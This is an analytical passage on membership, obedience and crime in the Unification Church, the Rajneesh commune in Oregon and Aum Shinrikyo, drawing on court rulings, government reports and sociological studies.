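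Some sellers were also prosecuted. The best-documented cases come from Japan, where believers sold personal seals, ornaments and Buddhist altar goods. The Tokyo High Court's decision of March 2026, published by Courts of Japan, lists the convictions. Between December 2007 and May 2009, courts fined seven believers and a company for intimidating customers into buying. In November 2009 a court convicted two more believers, who had sold seals for a company called Shinsei. They had stopped people in the street, taken them to the company's office and pressed them to buy. One or both received a suspended prison sentence. The penalties were mild, and the offences arose from ordinary selling that became too aggressive.

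Moon and his officials do not seem to have asked ordinary members to kill or injure anyone. Time notes that the church has shown none of the murderous tendencies of Peoples Temple or the Manson Family. But Moon once said that his followers would form a "Unification Crusade Army" if North Korea attacked the South, and church-owned factories in Korea made rifles and cannon. North Korea did not invade, so nobody knows how many members would have enlisted.

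### From centres to families

The couples whom Moon matched had children, and the church gradually became an organisation of families. By 2018, according to Barker, the church no longer expected most members to work for it, and it was likely to pay competitive salaries to those who did. Hendricks says that American membership levelled off at 2,000 to 2,500 families. A second-generation member might fundraise for a year, marry, find an ordinary job and attend on Sundays, moving from full-time to lay membership without leaving the church.

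According to figures a member gave Barker, worldwide attendance at worship in January 2014 was 115,862, including 49,103 in Japan, 27,690 in Korea, 5,663 in North America and 3,191 in Europe. These are the church's own numbers, so they may be too high, but the shares are probably more reliable than the totals. By then, the Western members whom most of the studies describe were a small minority.

Time estimates that about 70% of the church's worldwide funding came from Japan, which had only 42% of the attenders. If the two figures are comparable, Japan contributed about three times as much money per attender as the rest of the world. Moon gave a doctrinal reason for this, casting Japan as the "Eve nation", which had to pay for its sins during its colonial rule of Korea.

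Much of the earlier Japanese money came from selling. A former high-ranking Japanese member said that $800 million had gone from Japan to the United States between 1975 and 1984. Christianity Today cites Yoshikazu Soejima, who had edited the church's newspaper in Tokyo, as saying that most of the money came from the profits of a church-related retailer. He put Japanese membership at 8,000, against the church's claim of 300,000. Barker cites another report that Japanese members each raised $4,000 a month and together more than $100 million a year. At that rate, about 2,100 people, roughly a quarter of Soejima's 8,000, could raise $100 million a year. The reports are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion, but they are consistent with a small body of full-time sellers supporting much of the movement abroad.

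Believers also gave directly, often because the church taught that everyone's ancestors were in hell and that a donation could free them. According to Time, liberating all 430 generations of a family costs $12,420 in the United States and about $44,800 in Japan. A network of Japanese lawyers counted 34,537 complaints about the church's fundraising between 1987 and 2021, with losses of over $850 million, or about $25,000 per complaint. The customers in these cases lived outside the centres and never became full-time members, but some lost most of what they had.

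The best-known donor, the mother of Tetsuya Yamagami, went bankrupt. The Tokyo High Court refers to reports that she sold property and gave the church at least 100 million yen, about $670,000. On 8 July 2022 her son shot dead the former prime minister Shinzo Abe, whom he considered close to the church. A court later sentenced him to life in prison. His mother's case suggests that full-time members do not always run the greater risk, since a mother with property could lose the family's home, while a 22-year-old fundraiser with no savings could lose some years of youth.

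### The dissolution in Japan

From 1994, Japanese courts ordered the church to pay damages for believers' wrongful fundraising, partly on the ground that an organisation is liable for the people it uses, much as an employer is liable for its staff. After a search of Shinsei's offices in February 2009, the church told its local leaders to stay out of sales businesses and not to use ancestral karma to press for donations. Police arrested believers over Shinsei that June. The church's Japanese president resigned in July but returned to the post in 2012.

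In October 2023, after Abe's death had drawn attention to the donations, the government asked a court to dissolve the church as a religious corporation. The Tokyo High Court upheld a dissolution order on 4 March 2026. In June, the Supreme Court rejected the church's last appeal, calling the order necessary and unavoidable (Central News Agency, *Japan's Supreme Court rules for dissolution*, 2026). The order removed the corporation's legal status and tax privileges and put its property into liquidation, but it did not forbid belief or worship.

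In *Eight months after the Family Federation's dissolution*, Toshihiro Ota (2026) traces the donations to a doctrine that all property must return to God. He thinks the doctrine left believers' private property insecure and led them to give without regard to their families' finances. Ota, a scholar of religion, sympathises with the believers and was writing in a newspaper affiliated with the church, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility.

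The liquidation affected staff and lay believers differently. In *Report No. 7*, Ito (2026), the lawyer in charge, wrote in November that about 30 staff were left and that all but a few would lose their jobs on 10 December. Sekai Nippo's *Lost their place, cannot shake off the pain* (2026) reports that one dismissed employee also had to leave staff housing. Lay believers kept their jobs and homes but lost their churches. Ishii's *The reopening churches of the Family Federation* (2026) reports that believers in Fujisawa, south of Tokyo, met in hired halls for months and then rented part of their old building again from July.

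What has happened to giving is less clear. Ota says that the routine pressure to donate has disappeared for the time being. In *Devotions to free True Mother*, Kim (2026) reported in August that the church was still guiding Japanese believers towards donations after the dissolution order. Both could be right if the pressure has eased but not stopped. By late November, 411 people had filed claims against the dissolved corporation. Claimants have until May 2027 to file.

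### The Korean prosecutions

"True Mother" is Moon's widow, Han Hak-ja, who has led the church since he died in 2012. On 31 August 2026 a Seoul court sentenced her, at 83, to two years in prison. According to *South Korea's Unification Church leader gets two years in prison for corruption* (Lee, 2026), the court found that Han had given a diamond necklace and Chanel bags worth 83 million won, about $60,000, to Kim Keon Hee, the wife of the then president, Yoon Suk Yeol. She had also sent 100 million won in illegal political funds to Kweon Seong-dong, a lawmaker close to him. In return the church hoped for government support for its international projects.

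The people convicted with her were all senior. SBS's *Prosecutors again seek 13 years for Han Hak-ja* (2026) lists her former chief of staff; Yoon Young-ho, the former head of the church's world headquarters; and Yoon's wife, its former finance director. Yoon passed the gifts to the president's wife through a shaman. The court dismissed some other charges, including one that Han and her chief of staff had ordered the destruction of evidence, because they fell outside the special prosecutor's remit.

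Han denies everything and says that Yoon Young-ho acted on his own to raise his standing in the church, but the judges did not accept this. In November an appeal court revoked her bail because she had left the hospital where she was supposed to stay and visited the church's palace. Prosecutors again asked for a 13-year sentence, and the appeal court is due to rule on 24 December (Lee Seon-min, 2026, *Appeal ruling for Han Hak-ja next month*).

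A separate investigation found 219 illegal donations to 132 politicians between 2019 and 2025, worth 189 million won. The average donation was less than a million won, or several hundred dollars. UA.News' *Unification Church leader Han Hak-ja appeals Seoul verdict* reports that investigators found too little evidence that Han had directed the donations. This many donations may have needed the help of many local officials, while the necklace and the 100 million won passed through only a handful of people.

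In the 1970s, full-time members both did the selling and bore the cost, since they sold the flowers and handed over the takings. In Japan, much of the cost fell on lay believers and on customers who had never joined, while sellers and local leaders did the persuading. Four people at the top arranged the Korean bribes, which came out of church funds. Ordinary believers did not have to approve of the bribes or even know about them, as long as they kept giving money to a church whose accounts they did not control.

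## The Rajneesh movement: Oregon commune residents and followers elsewhere

Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, later known as Osho, was a university professor in India before he became a full-time guru. In 1974 he opened an ashram, or residential religious centre, in the city of Pune, where followers combined meditation with group therapy. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Osho/Rajneesh Timeline*, close to 30,000 Westerners a year visited it at its height around 1976. By 1981 the Indian government was investigating the movement for offences including tax evasion and smuggling, and Rajneesh moved to the United States. His followers paid $5.9 million for a ranch in central Oregon and built a town on it called Rajneeshpuram, which lasted until the end of 1985.

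### Sannyasins, festival visitors and residents

Rajneesh's initiated followers called themselves sannyasins. They took a new Indian name, wore orange and later red or purple clothes, and carried a locket with his picture. They did not have to live with him. Many Westerners went home after visiting India, and some opened meditation centres, restaurants and discos. The World Religions and Spirituality Project, citing the sociologist Lewis Carter among others, estimates that the movement had more than 25,000 committed devotees worldwide around 1976 and that recruitment then stagnated.

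Estimates of the number of residents in Oregon differ by a factor of two. Marion Goldman, a University of Oregon sociologist who visited the town ten times, gives a peak of about 2,000 in The Conversation's *I did research at Rajneeshpuram, and here is what I learned*, and up to 2,500 long-term residents in Oregon Humanities' *Second-Chance Family*. Appeals court judge Canby gives approximately 4,000 in *United States v. Croft* (1997). His figure may include the roughly 1,500 homeless people whom the commune brought in for a few weeks in 1984, which would explain the difference from Goldman's 2,500.

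Canby also says that as many as 10,000 to 15,000 followers came to the commune's annual celebrations. If the movement still had about 25,000 members, residents were 8% to 10% of the total, and roughly half of all sannyasins were willing to travel to a remote ranch for a festival. Many lay followers were evidently keen, even though they did not live at the commune.

Most residents had followed Rajneesh for years before they moved to Oregon. Psychologists from the University of Oregon surveyed the town in 1983 and published the results as *Who lives in Utopia?* (1987). *Rajneeshpuram Residents Profile*, Roshani's summary of the results on a website sympathetic to the movement, reports that three quarters of the residents had been sannyasins for more than three years and 63% had already lived at another of Rajneesh's centres. Much of the difference between residents and other sannyasins may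 therefore have existed before the residents arrived.

### Work, money and housing

The commune relied on its residents' unpaid work. Building crews worked around the clock, and people in the fields and greenhouses worked twelve-hour days. Goldman reports that some suffered permanent injuries from the labour. Residents described work as a form of meditation, and one lawyer told Goldman how much she enjoyed long shifts with friends who shared her ideals. The commune nearly always gave accomplished women jobs like their old ones, so they could continue in their professions, though without a salary. Psychologists led therapy groups, city planners laid out roads, and lawyers did legal work.

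A handful of wealthy residents gave up much more. Each invested hundreds of thousands of dollars in the town and lost it. Helen Byron, who had lent the commune money, sued to get it back after she left. A jury awarded her $1.7 million in compensatory and punitive damages, but most people who had put money into the town won no such verdict.

Housing and work depended on the favour of Ma Anand Sheela, Rajneesh's personal secretary, who ran the town from day to day. Goldman describes Veena, a former fashion model who had sewn Rajneesh's robes since the 1970s. Sheela resented her closeness to him, evicted her from her room in his compound and sent her to live alone in a makeshift shelter and tend bean sprouts. Later Sheela put her in a draughty cabin with seven others and assigned her to a night construction crew, where the heavy machinery terrified her. Veena put up with all of it, and Rajneesh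 eventually heard about it from his doctor and gave her back her old room and job.

Sheela told another resident to check on Veena but not to talk to her, saying she was dangerous. He talked to her anyway, and soon he was bringing her snacks. He probably lost little by disobeying, but his behaviour shows that residents did not always obey even direct orders.

Leaving was easier for these residents than for someone who had grown up in the Sea Org. About two thirds had university degrees, and 36% had a master's or a doctorate. Most of the accomplished women in Goldman's study later returned to their old professions or started new ones. A resident with savings in the commune, or a foreigner who depended on it for a visa, had more to lose by leaving.

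### What the surveys found

Residents did well on the standard mental health questionnaires in the 1983 survey. Their perceived stress scores averaged 15.2, compared with 23.3 in a study of the general population. Their depression scores averaged 5.9, while white Americans in another study averaged between 7.9 and 9.3. Residents also had higher self-esteem, and 93% rated their satisfaction with life in the top two categories.

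These results count against the idea that residents obeyed because they were desperate or mentally fragile. They are weaker evidence that the commune made people happy, because the comparison groups were less educated, unhappy members had probably left or never moved in, and residents may have wanted to impress outside researchers. The survey also came a year before the poisonings, when the conflict with the rest of Oregon was less severe.

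Goldman talked with almost 100 residents and concentrated on well-educated women in their thirties and forties with high incomes. Many had left relationships, successful careers and occasionally young children. They told her they had felt anxious and lonely despite their professional success, and forced to choose between work and marriage. Rajneesh told them that women could do anything as well as men or better. Most of the men felt they had a personal relationship with him, even those who had never met him.

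For his first three years in Oregon, Rajneesh spoke only to a handful of personal staff. Other residents saw him on his afternoon drive, when they lined the road and put roses on the bonnet of his Rolls-Royce. Sheela passed on his orders, and below her a group of "department coordinators" ran areas such as finances, construction and security. Ordinary residents could not easily find out whether an order came from Rajneesh or from Sheela.

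### The homeless recruits

By 1984 the town's future depended partly on local politics. Opponents' court challenge to its charter had restricted new building, and residents believed that the Wasco County elections on 6 November would affect later land-use decisions. In 1982 dozens of sannyasins had moved to Antelope, a small town nearby, and used their votes to take over its council. They renamed the town Rajneesh.

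The county had about 21,000 people, so this time Sheela needed many more votes. In September 1984 the commune began bringing in homeless people, mostly men, from cities across the United States. It called the programme Share-A-Home and presented it as rehabilitation. The World Religions and Spirituality Project gives the number of recruits as 1,500 in one place and over 2,000 in another. The state responded by interviewing every new applicant for voter registration in the county. The sannyasins' candidates withdrew, and within a month of the new procedure fewer than 50 recruits remained, about 3% of the lower total.

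The homeless recruits lived in the same town as the committed residents and had daily contact with them, but very few became members. This fits Lofland and Stark's model, in which intensive contact turns people into deployable agents only if they already believe. Sheela had chosen the recruits for their votes, regardless of their beliefs. The sannyasins in Antelope were already believers, and they had moved there and voted as the leaders wished.

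However, not all the recruits left by choice. According to Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election*, once watchdog groups called for a fraud investigation, the commune dumped hundreds of them in Portland and The Dalles, the county seat. Some later recalled getting frostbite because the commune had evicted them during a freeze. The 3% therefore reflects the commune's wish to be rid of them as well as their own loyalty. Their stay was also short, and nobody knows how many would have become sannyasins after a year. The episode does show that, after a few weeks of providing food, housing and company, Sheela had a group she could not use and no longer wanted.

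### The poisonings

The plotters also tried to reduce the number of people who would vote against them. In September and October 1984, commune members contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles with salmonella as a trial run for election day, when they hoped to make many residents too ill to vote. Török, Tauxe and colleagues (1997), in *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination*, identified 751 people who fell ill. At least 45 went to hospital, and nobody died.

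The illness came in two waves. Among patients for whom Török and colleagues had a date of onset, 88 fell ill in the first wave and 586 in the second. Informants said the saboteurs were disappointed that their first attempts had made too few people ill. Some members therefore seem to have tried again after learning that they had already done harm, so it is hard to argue that they misunderstood the order.

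Few people took part in the poisonings. An article on the blog of Oxford University Press (2009) estimates that probably no more than a dozen leaders were fully aware of them or involved in them. Goldman puts the number at a handful. When Rajneesh denounced Sheela in 1985, he blamed her and a circle of about 24 people for all the crimes. A dozen would be about 0.5% of 2,500 residents, and 24 would be about 1%. Rajneesh had reasons to blame a small group that did not include him, but the other two estimates are even lower. Prosecutors charged only two people with the poisonings. Both pleaded guilty in 1986 and received sentences of four and a half years.

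The group kept its role secret for about a year. Public health investigators considered sabotage early on but rejected it, partly because they could see no motive and nobody had claimed responsibility. The restaurants' employees had not taken part. Investigators learned of the group's role only after the commune had begun to collapse, when the FBI searched its medical facilities and members started to testify.

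Many residents told Goldman that they had not known the extent of Sheela's crimes until she left. This is believable, though they had an obvious reason to say it. Goldman noticed nothing during her own visits, and Sheela would have gained little by telling hundreds of people about a plan that a dozen could carry out. Like the members of the secret units in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese movement that later attacked the Tokyo subway, the plotters lived among a much larger group of full-time members.

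Other offences must have involved more people. Federal authorities were investigating numerous sham marriages that had allowed foreign followers to settle in the United States, and each one needed at least two people willing to deceive the government. Former residents told Goldman that such crimes were minor and had never directly hurt anyone. Residents' willingness to break immigration law is therefore weak evidence of how many would have agreed to poison strangers.

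### The plot against Charles Turner

Charles Turner was the United States Attorney for Oregon, the state's chief federal prosecutor. According to Canby, the plan to kill him followed the marriage investigation and the Byron verdict. Immediately after the verdict, Sheela told several coordinators that the commune would never get a fair trial in Oregon and that its members would have to take the law into their own hands. At a later meeting she said they would have to assassinate some of the commune's enemies, including Turner.

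Susan Hagan, who ran construction and security, then spoke in support of Sheela and said she would chair the meeting so that everyone would know Sheela was not forcing them. Witnesses said that Hagan later counted who was "in or out", joined the killing team and settled a dispute over who would pull the trigger. Sally-Anne Croft, the head of finance, was supposed to supply money for guns and passports. Two conspirators, Jane Stork and Phyllis Caldwell, travelled to Texas and New Mexico and bought handguns, while others watched Turner and got his photograph.

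Hagan's count would be the best evidence of how many people refused, but Canby does not report it. He does describe Jorg Dauscher, who attended a few of the meetings but was never charged with the murder conspiracy. Attending a meeting did not amount to joining the plot. It is also unclear whether anyone who was "out" tried to stop the others or warned Turner.

Canby names nine conspirators, including Sheela. Most held senior posts, among them Croft, Hagan, David Knapp, who was the town's mayor, and Richard Langford, the security force's weapons expert. Canby describes Caldwell, the exception, simply as a member of the community. The leaders seem to have looked for accomplices mainly among people they already knew and trusted, and they found enough without asking the rest of the residents.

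The conspirators never attacked Turner. One of them threw the handguns into a lake, with the approval of others, and several soon left the town. Their hesitation suggests that they found it easier to agree to a murder in a meeting than to commit one. But at least one member of the group was prepared to go through with a killing. Stork, an associate of Sheela's, later pleaded guilty to attempted murder for injecting Rajneesh's doctor with poison at a festival, which put him in hospital for weeks.

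The evidence for what happened in the meetings has weaknesses. Croft and Hagan disputed much of it, and the five main prosecution witnesses had all taken part in the plot and received lenient treatment for testifying. One of them, Caldwell, had lost her memory of these events for three years. Stork denied that Croft and Hagan had been at the meeting where the plot began. The jury still convicted both women in 1995, and each received five years in prison. In upholding the verdicts, the appeal court accepted the prosecution's version of the facts, as appeal courts do after a conviction.

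Sheela's circle did not stay loyal for long under pressure. Five of the nine named conspirators testified for the government, including Ava Avalos, who revealed the plot and received full immunity. Croft and Hagan stood trial. Sheela served 29 months for other crimes and then settled in Switzerland. Stork stayed in Germany, out of reach of American prosecutors.

Nobody proved that Rajneesh knew about the plot. In the Los Angeles Times' *Assassination Plots on Guru's Behalf Alleged*, a federal prosecutor said he could not link Rajneesh to the murder attempts, but that Rajneesh's followers would act on his behalf. If Rajneesh did not know, the conspirators were willing to kill on the word of his secretary, whose religious authority came only from him.

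### The end of the commune

Sheela and members of her circle fled on 13 September 1985. Three days later Rajneesh publicly accused her of the poisonings and attempted murder, and invited the police in. Residents cheered as her official robes burned. Federal agents arrested Rajneesh in North Carolina on 28 October as he tried to leave the country. He pleaded no contest to two counts of immigration fraud and left the United States in November. The commune disbanded that autumn and closed early in 1986, so around 2,000 people moved out within about five months.

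This was faster than anything in the Sea Org or the Unification Church, but disillusionment was not the only cause. Rajneesh had gone, the ranch was for sale and there was no longer a town to live in. Most residents told Goldman that they doubted Rajneesh's claim to have known nothing about Sheela's activities, but the devotees she interviewed kept believing in him for months after the disclosures.

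Latkin, Sundberg and colleagues (1994), in *Feelings after the Fall*, surveyed 231 former residents, roughly a tenth of the total, by post 16 to 24 months after they had left. Respondents still associated with the movement and felt positive about their time in Oregon. Their descriptions of their relationship with Rajneesh had changed since they lived there, which Latkin and colleagues thought might show that charisma is transient. People who had cut all ties were probably harder to find and less interested in answering, so the results may overstate how many remained followers.

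Goldman's two accounts of former residents' later years seem to conflict. In Oregon Humanities she writes that most former residents continue to adore Rajneesh, and that most who spent at least two years in the town keep in touch. In The Conversation she reports that very few people in her 1997 follow-up survey said they still believed in him, although they remembered Oregon fondly. That survey came from her study of accomplished women, who may have had more to return to than other residents. Former members can also still love Rajneesh and their friends from the movement without believing what he taught.

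Rajneesh reopened the Pune ashram in 1987 and died in 1990. He had chosen 21 devotees to run the movement after him, and by 2012 at least 17 of them had quit. Some left to become independent teachers or start their own centres, so quitting did not necessarily mean they had lost their faith. The movement still had more than 200 small meditation centres around the world in 2014.

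## Aum Shinrikyo: renunciates and lay believers

Shoko Asahara started a yoga and meditation group in Tokyo in 1984 with fifteen followers and renamed it Aum Shinrikyo in 1987. He taught that the world was heading for catastrophe and that enough enlightened disciples could avert it. By 1990 he had given up on saving most people and was preparing for a final war. Unlike the poisoners in Oregon, who killed nobody, members of Aum killed repeatedly over six years. They murdered a lawyer, Tsutsumi Sakamoto, with his wife and baby son in November 1989. They released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The subway attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, and a 14th victim died of its after-effects in 2020.

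### Leaving home

Aum took its two kinds of membership from Buddhism. Renunciates, called *shukkesha* in Japanese, left their families and lived in Aum's communes under Asahara's rules, while lay believers stayed in their own homes. The first disciples renounced the world in 1987, and in 1988 Aum opened what became its main commune in Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*, the group required members to sign over their estates. It could hardly have enforced this on thousands of people living at home, so the rule probably applied mainly to renunciates. Lay believers with property also came under pressure. In early 1995 one follower went into hiding because she feared that Aum would take everything she owned. Members seized her brother to find out where she was, and he died of the anaesthetics they gave him.

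Followers could also buy one of Asahara's hairs for 1,000 yen or a cup of his used bathwater for 20,000 to 30,000 yen. Donations like these, along with income from yoga classes and health food, paid for land and equipment. Lay believers therefore helped pay for Aum's weapons, whether or not they knew about them.

The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* gives about 1,100 renunciates in 1995 and a peak Japanese membership of perhaps 10,000. Japan's Ministry of Justice's *Internal Situation of 2021* gives 11,400 members in Japan in 1995. On either total, renunciates were about a tenth of the membership, close to the share of Rajneesh's followers who lived in Oregon. Most young Japanese found the fasting, the beatings and the break with family unattractive. Asahara had wanted far more disciples, but these demands selected a small group who had already accepted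 a great deal for him.

Figures for followers abroad are much less certain. Aum claimed about 40,000 members worldwide in 1995, and ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* gives a peak of 30,000 "in Russia and elsewhere". Subtracting the 11,400 Japanese members from Aum's claim leaves just under 29,000, so the ABC figure may also come from Aum. The US State Department later counted about 300 members in Russia. If nearly 30,000 Russians had belonged, the movement there would have lost 99% of them, compared with about 91% in Japan, where police arrested the whole leadership. More likely, many of the Russians counted had never made a serious commitment. Only the Japanese figures are reliable enough to compare renunciates with lay believers.

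### Training in obedience

Asahara ranked the renunciates by how far he thought their practice had advanced. To rise, they had to show devotion to him, undergo his initiations and endure extreme austerities. He gave a select few a "holy name". In June 1994 he reorganised Aum as a rival government with 22 ministries, each under a senior disciple. A high rank could therefore bring control of money and people, and it depended on Asahara's approval. The World Religions and Spirituality Project reports that senior disciples competed for his favour by suggesting people to kill.

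The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Thirty Years after the Subway Sarin Attack, Aum Shinrikyo Today* describes a form of training called *mahamudra*. Disciples had to give up their own will and carry out Asahara's orders blindly, with the aim of seeing and thinking exactly as he did. In January 1987 Asahara told a seminar that a disciple whose head was full of the guru would die and even kill for him. The ministry's Public Security Intelligence Agency argues that disciples carried out the sarin attacks as *mahamudra*. The agency monitors Aum's successors and has an interest in stressing the danger of the teachings they inherited. But Asahara gave the sermon two years before the first murder, so he did not make up the demand afterwards to excuse the killing.

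In the autumn of 1988 Asahara grew impatient with disciples who were progressing slowly, including his wife, and began beating them. Training could also involve isolation, and one of the headquarters buildings had a container for solitary practice.

Aum taught that anyone living in the ordinary world built up bad karma and would spend ages in hell. A renunciate who believed this would expect to suffer in hell for leaving, as well as lose housing, savings and friends.

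### Killing as a favour to the victim

The disciple Terayuki Majima died in the autumn of 1988 during austerities that Asahara had ordered, and Aum's leaders hid the death. Shuji Taguchi, who had helped hide it, lost his faith in Asahara and decided to leave and tell the public. In February 1989 senior disciples strangled him on Asahara's orders.

Asahara explained Taguchi's murder with a doctrine called *poa*. The term had meant a ritual that an advanced practitioner performed to help a dead person towards a better rebirth, but it now also covered killing somebody to stop them from committing a terrible sin. By betraying Aum, Taguchi would have condemned himself to ages in hell, so killing him was supposed to have saved him. Aum later applied the same reasoning to anyone who lived outside it, since it believed they were bound for hell.

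A disciple who believed in *poa* had lost the most obvious reason to refuse an order to kill, because the murder was supposed to benefit the victim. This belief probably explains little about the first murder, though. Taguchi was about to expose a death, so the leaders had a practical motive to silence him, and Asahara adapted the doctrine to justify killing him. Disciples who killed later had often heard the doctrine before they received their orders, so it could have influenced their decisions.

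### Violence against leavers

Some renunciates escaped, but senior members often stopped others by force, or kidnapped them and took them back to Kamikuishiki, believing they were rescuing them from hell. The Sea Org's blow drills, by contrast, seem to have relied mainly on persuasion.

*Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, summarises the 13 cases in which a court convicted Asahara. Four concern the two sarin attacks, a sarin plant and the production of rifles. In the other nine, the victims were followers whom Asahara distrusted or who wanted to leave, supposed spies, or outsiders who had helped followers or spoken up for them. Prosecutors limited the number of charges to speed up the trial, so this is not a full list.

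In one of these cases, in January 1994, a male follower and the son of a sick female follower broke into a commune to take her away from Aum, and members caught them. Asahara told the son to kill the other man, and the son strangled him while senior followers held the victim down. The son was surrounded by people who had shown that they would use violence, so his compliance is evidence of fear and shows little about how many renunciates would have killed out of devotion.

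In December 1994 members killed a company employee in Osaka whom Asahara had decided was a spy. The employee knew a lay follower who was said to be forming his own faction, and Asahara had ordered a background check on that follower. Living at home gave lay believers more room to organise against Asahara, but it did not protect them or the people around them from him.

The violence also suggests that Asahara did not trust the training to keep people in the group. Aum kidnapped some of its full-time members, which it would not have needed to do if all of them had been as devoted as its doctrine required.

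### How many took part

Japanese courts sentenced Asahara and twelve disciples to death for murder and gave more than 100 other members prison sentences. The state executed all thirteen in July 2018. Nobutaka Inoue's *The Development of Debates Prompted by the Aum Shinrikyo Incidents* (2018) describes the twelve disciples as former senior members and puts the number of killings established in the criminal cases at 28. ABC News counts 27 deaths.

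The five members who released the sarin on the subway were about 0.5% of the 1,100 renunciates, and the twelve disciples sentenced to death were about 1.1%. These shares are close to the estimates for the Oregon poisonings.

Neither figure counts everyone involved in killing. Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon, was one of the five subway attackers but is not among the thirteen on Inoue's list. Hideo Murai, who was central to the weapons programme, was stabbed to death in public in April 1995, so he never stood trial. The ministry's summary attributes the Matsumoto attack to "top followers" acting on Asahara's instructions, but does not give their number.

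The share is much larger if it includes everyone the courts convicted. More than 100 people were convicted, which would be about a tenth of the renunciates if nearly all of those convicted were renunciates. Their offences included murder, joining lethal conspiracies and making illegal weapons. Aum nearly completed a chemical plant and set out to make 1,000 automatic rifles, which required many more workers than killing someone by strangling. Some of these workers may never have met a victim. Asahara could get a chemist to make a poison without finding out whether that chemist would also have released it on a train.

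Asahara gave his orders to a few senior disciples whom he knew well, so most of the remaining nine tenths of the renunciates probably never had to decide whether to obey or refuse.

### What other renunciates knew

Aum's hierarchy hid each department's activities from the others. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, many members, even senior ones, appear not to have known the extent of the weapons programme at Kamikuishiki. Some of these members lived in the same commune as the laboratories.

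Members had plenty of hints about the sarin. Asahara talked about it in his sermons from 1993, and members sang songs praising it. Before the subway attack, Japanese newspapers reported traces of sarin at or near the commune. But Asahara also said that the Japanese and American governments had sprayed the commune with sarin, which gave loyal members another explanation for the reports. Aum publicly denied any part in the Matsumoto attack.

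Aum talked about sarin more publicly than it did about its justification for killing. It explained that justification most fully in a photocopied collection of 57 lectures, which it used to train senior disciples and never officially published. Many renunciates must have known that their guru expected a war and considered outsiders enemies, but far fewer knew that colleagues had already killed people. Lay believers, who rarely or never saw the communes, would have known even less. After the arrests, all of them had good reason to play down what they had known.

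### What the killers felt

Tomomasa Nakagawa, a qualified doctor, took part in the murder of the Sakamoto family. He later said he had felt elated when Asahara chose him for this "salvation mission". He took the order as proof that he had advanced beyond ordinary morality and that his guru had noticed. Refusing would have meant giving up the recognition that years of austerity had been meant to earn, so he might have found it much harder to refuse than somebody who felt only fear.

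Generalising from Nakagawa is risky. He gave his account of his feelings after his arrest, when it might have seemed better to appear a sincere believer than a murderer who knew what he was doing. He could also have felt both elated at being chosen and horrified by the act itself.

Taguchi is the clearest case of a participant who doubted. He had already broken the law for Aum by helping to hide Majima's death before he turned against Asahara. His murder would have warned any other participant who had second thoughts and knew how he had died. Some of the killers' silence over the next six years may therefore have come from fear as well as conviction.

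Hayashi and other senior members broke that silence in custody, where they began confessing within about two months of the attack. Their statements led the police to the bodies of the Sakamoto family. At his trial, Asahara denied responsibility and blamed his disciples.

### The collapse after March 1995

Police raided Aum's buildings two days after the subway attack and arrested hundreds of members over the following months, including its entire leadership. Between 80% and 90% of members left. A court revoked Aum's status as a religious corporation later that year, and the liquidators used its property to compensate victims. The government considered banning the group but decided against it in 1997, partly out of concern for members' freedom of religion.

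The remaining members renamed the group Aleph in 2000. Fumihiro Joyu, who had run Aum's Moscow operation, left in 2007 to found Hikari no Wa, which claims to have rejected Asahara. Joyu was perhaps the most senior figure who took no direct part in the violence, though he had served time for perjury. A third group, led by a senior member called Yamada, broke away from Aleph in January 2015.

Some followers in Russia were willing to take serious risks for Asahara even after he had spent six years in custody. In 2001 the Russian authorities arrested several who were planning to bomb the Imperial Palace in Tokyo as part of a scheme to free him.

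According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, membership in Japan fell from 11,400 in 1995 to about 1,000 in 1997, then recovered to 1,500 and later 1,650, where it still stood in 2021. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's 2026 yearbook reports that it had fallen to about 1,600 by January 2025. The agency's fact sheet for the end of February 2025 divides the 1,600 into about 250 renunciates and 1,350 lay believers, and lists 30 facilities in 15 prefectures.

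| | 1995 | February 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renunciates | about 1,100 | about 250 | −77% |
| Lay believers | about 10,300 | about 1,350 | −87% |
| Renunciates' share | 10% | 16% | |

The 1995 lay figure is the official total minus the 1,100 renunciates. Renunciates have declined less than lay believers, even though they suffered most from the arrests and the loss of the communes. These are totals at two dates, so they do not show how many individuals stayed throughout.

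According to the ministry, most live-in members of Aleph and the Yamada group in 2021, and all those of Hikari no Wa, had belonged to Aum since before the subway attack, or for at least 26 years. If there were about 250 renunciates in 2021 as well, more than 125 of them had joined before the attack, equivalent to at least 11% of the 1995 core. Some of them may have been lay believers in 1995 and become renunciates later. Lay membership seems to turn over faster. In an earlier yearbook, the agency describes people leaving while the groups recruit many new, mostly young members every year.

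### The two layers under restrictions

Japan has kept the successor groups under surveillance since 2000, inspecting them and requiring reports every three months. Since March 2023 it has also barred Aleph from using all or part of certain buildings and from accepting donations, because Aleph did not report all its assets. Aleph still owed victims compensation under a 2020 Supreme Court ruling.

Aleph's renunciates and lay believers have responded differently to the ban on using some of its buildings. After a decision of September 2023, Aleph stopped lay believers from visiting its buildings, told them to practise at home and broadcast events to them online, sometimes from vehicles. The renunciates kept holding seminars in buildings or rooms that the ban did not cover, and moved between newly acquired properties. Gunma Prefecture reported about 250 renunciates and 1,400 lay believers in 2024,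 so the fall of 50 members by February 2025 was entirely among lay believers, unless rounding hides a small loss of renunciates. The agency attributes the fall to departures and stalled recruitment. Closing the meeting halls evidently weakened the lay following more than the renunciates.

Both renunciates and lay members still take small legal risks. In 2021 police arrested a live-in member who had presented recruitment for Aleph as a yoga course, and a lay member who had rented a flat for recruiting but claimed it was a home. In 2016 a renunciate hid a list of members in a lay visitor's luggage to try to keep it from inspectors. The offences on the agency's list since 2018 are mostly frauds, sales violations and obstruction of inspections, which are far less serious than Aum's crimes in the 1990s.

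Sources disagree about how dangerous the successor groups are. The agency maintains that all three remain under Asahara's influence and keep doctrines that encourage murder. The World Religions and Spirituality Project says that only around 1,000 members remain and that they have renounced violence. The agency has access to the groups' buildings and has found Asahara's photograph and recorded sermons there, but revering a guru is weak evidence that someone would kill for him. The agency also needs a finding that the groups are still dangerous to keep its powers over them.

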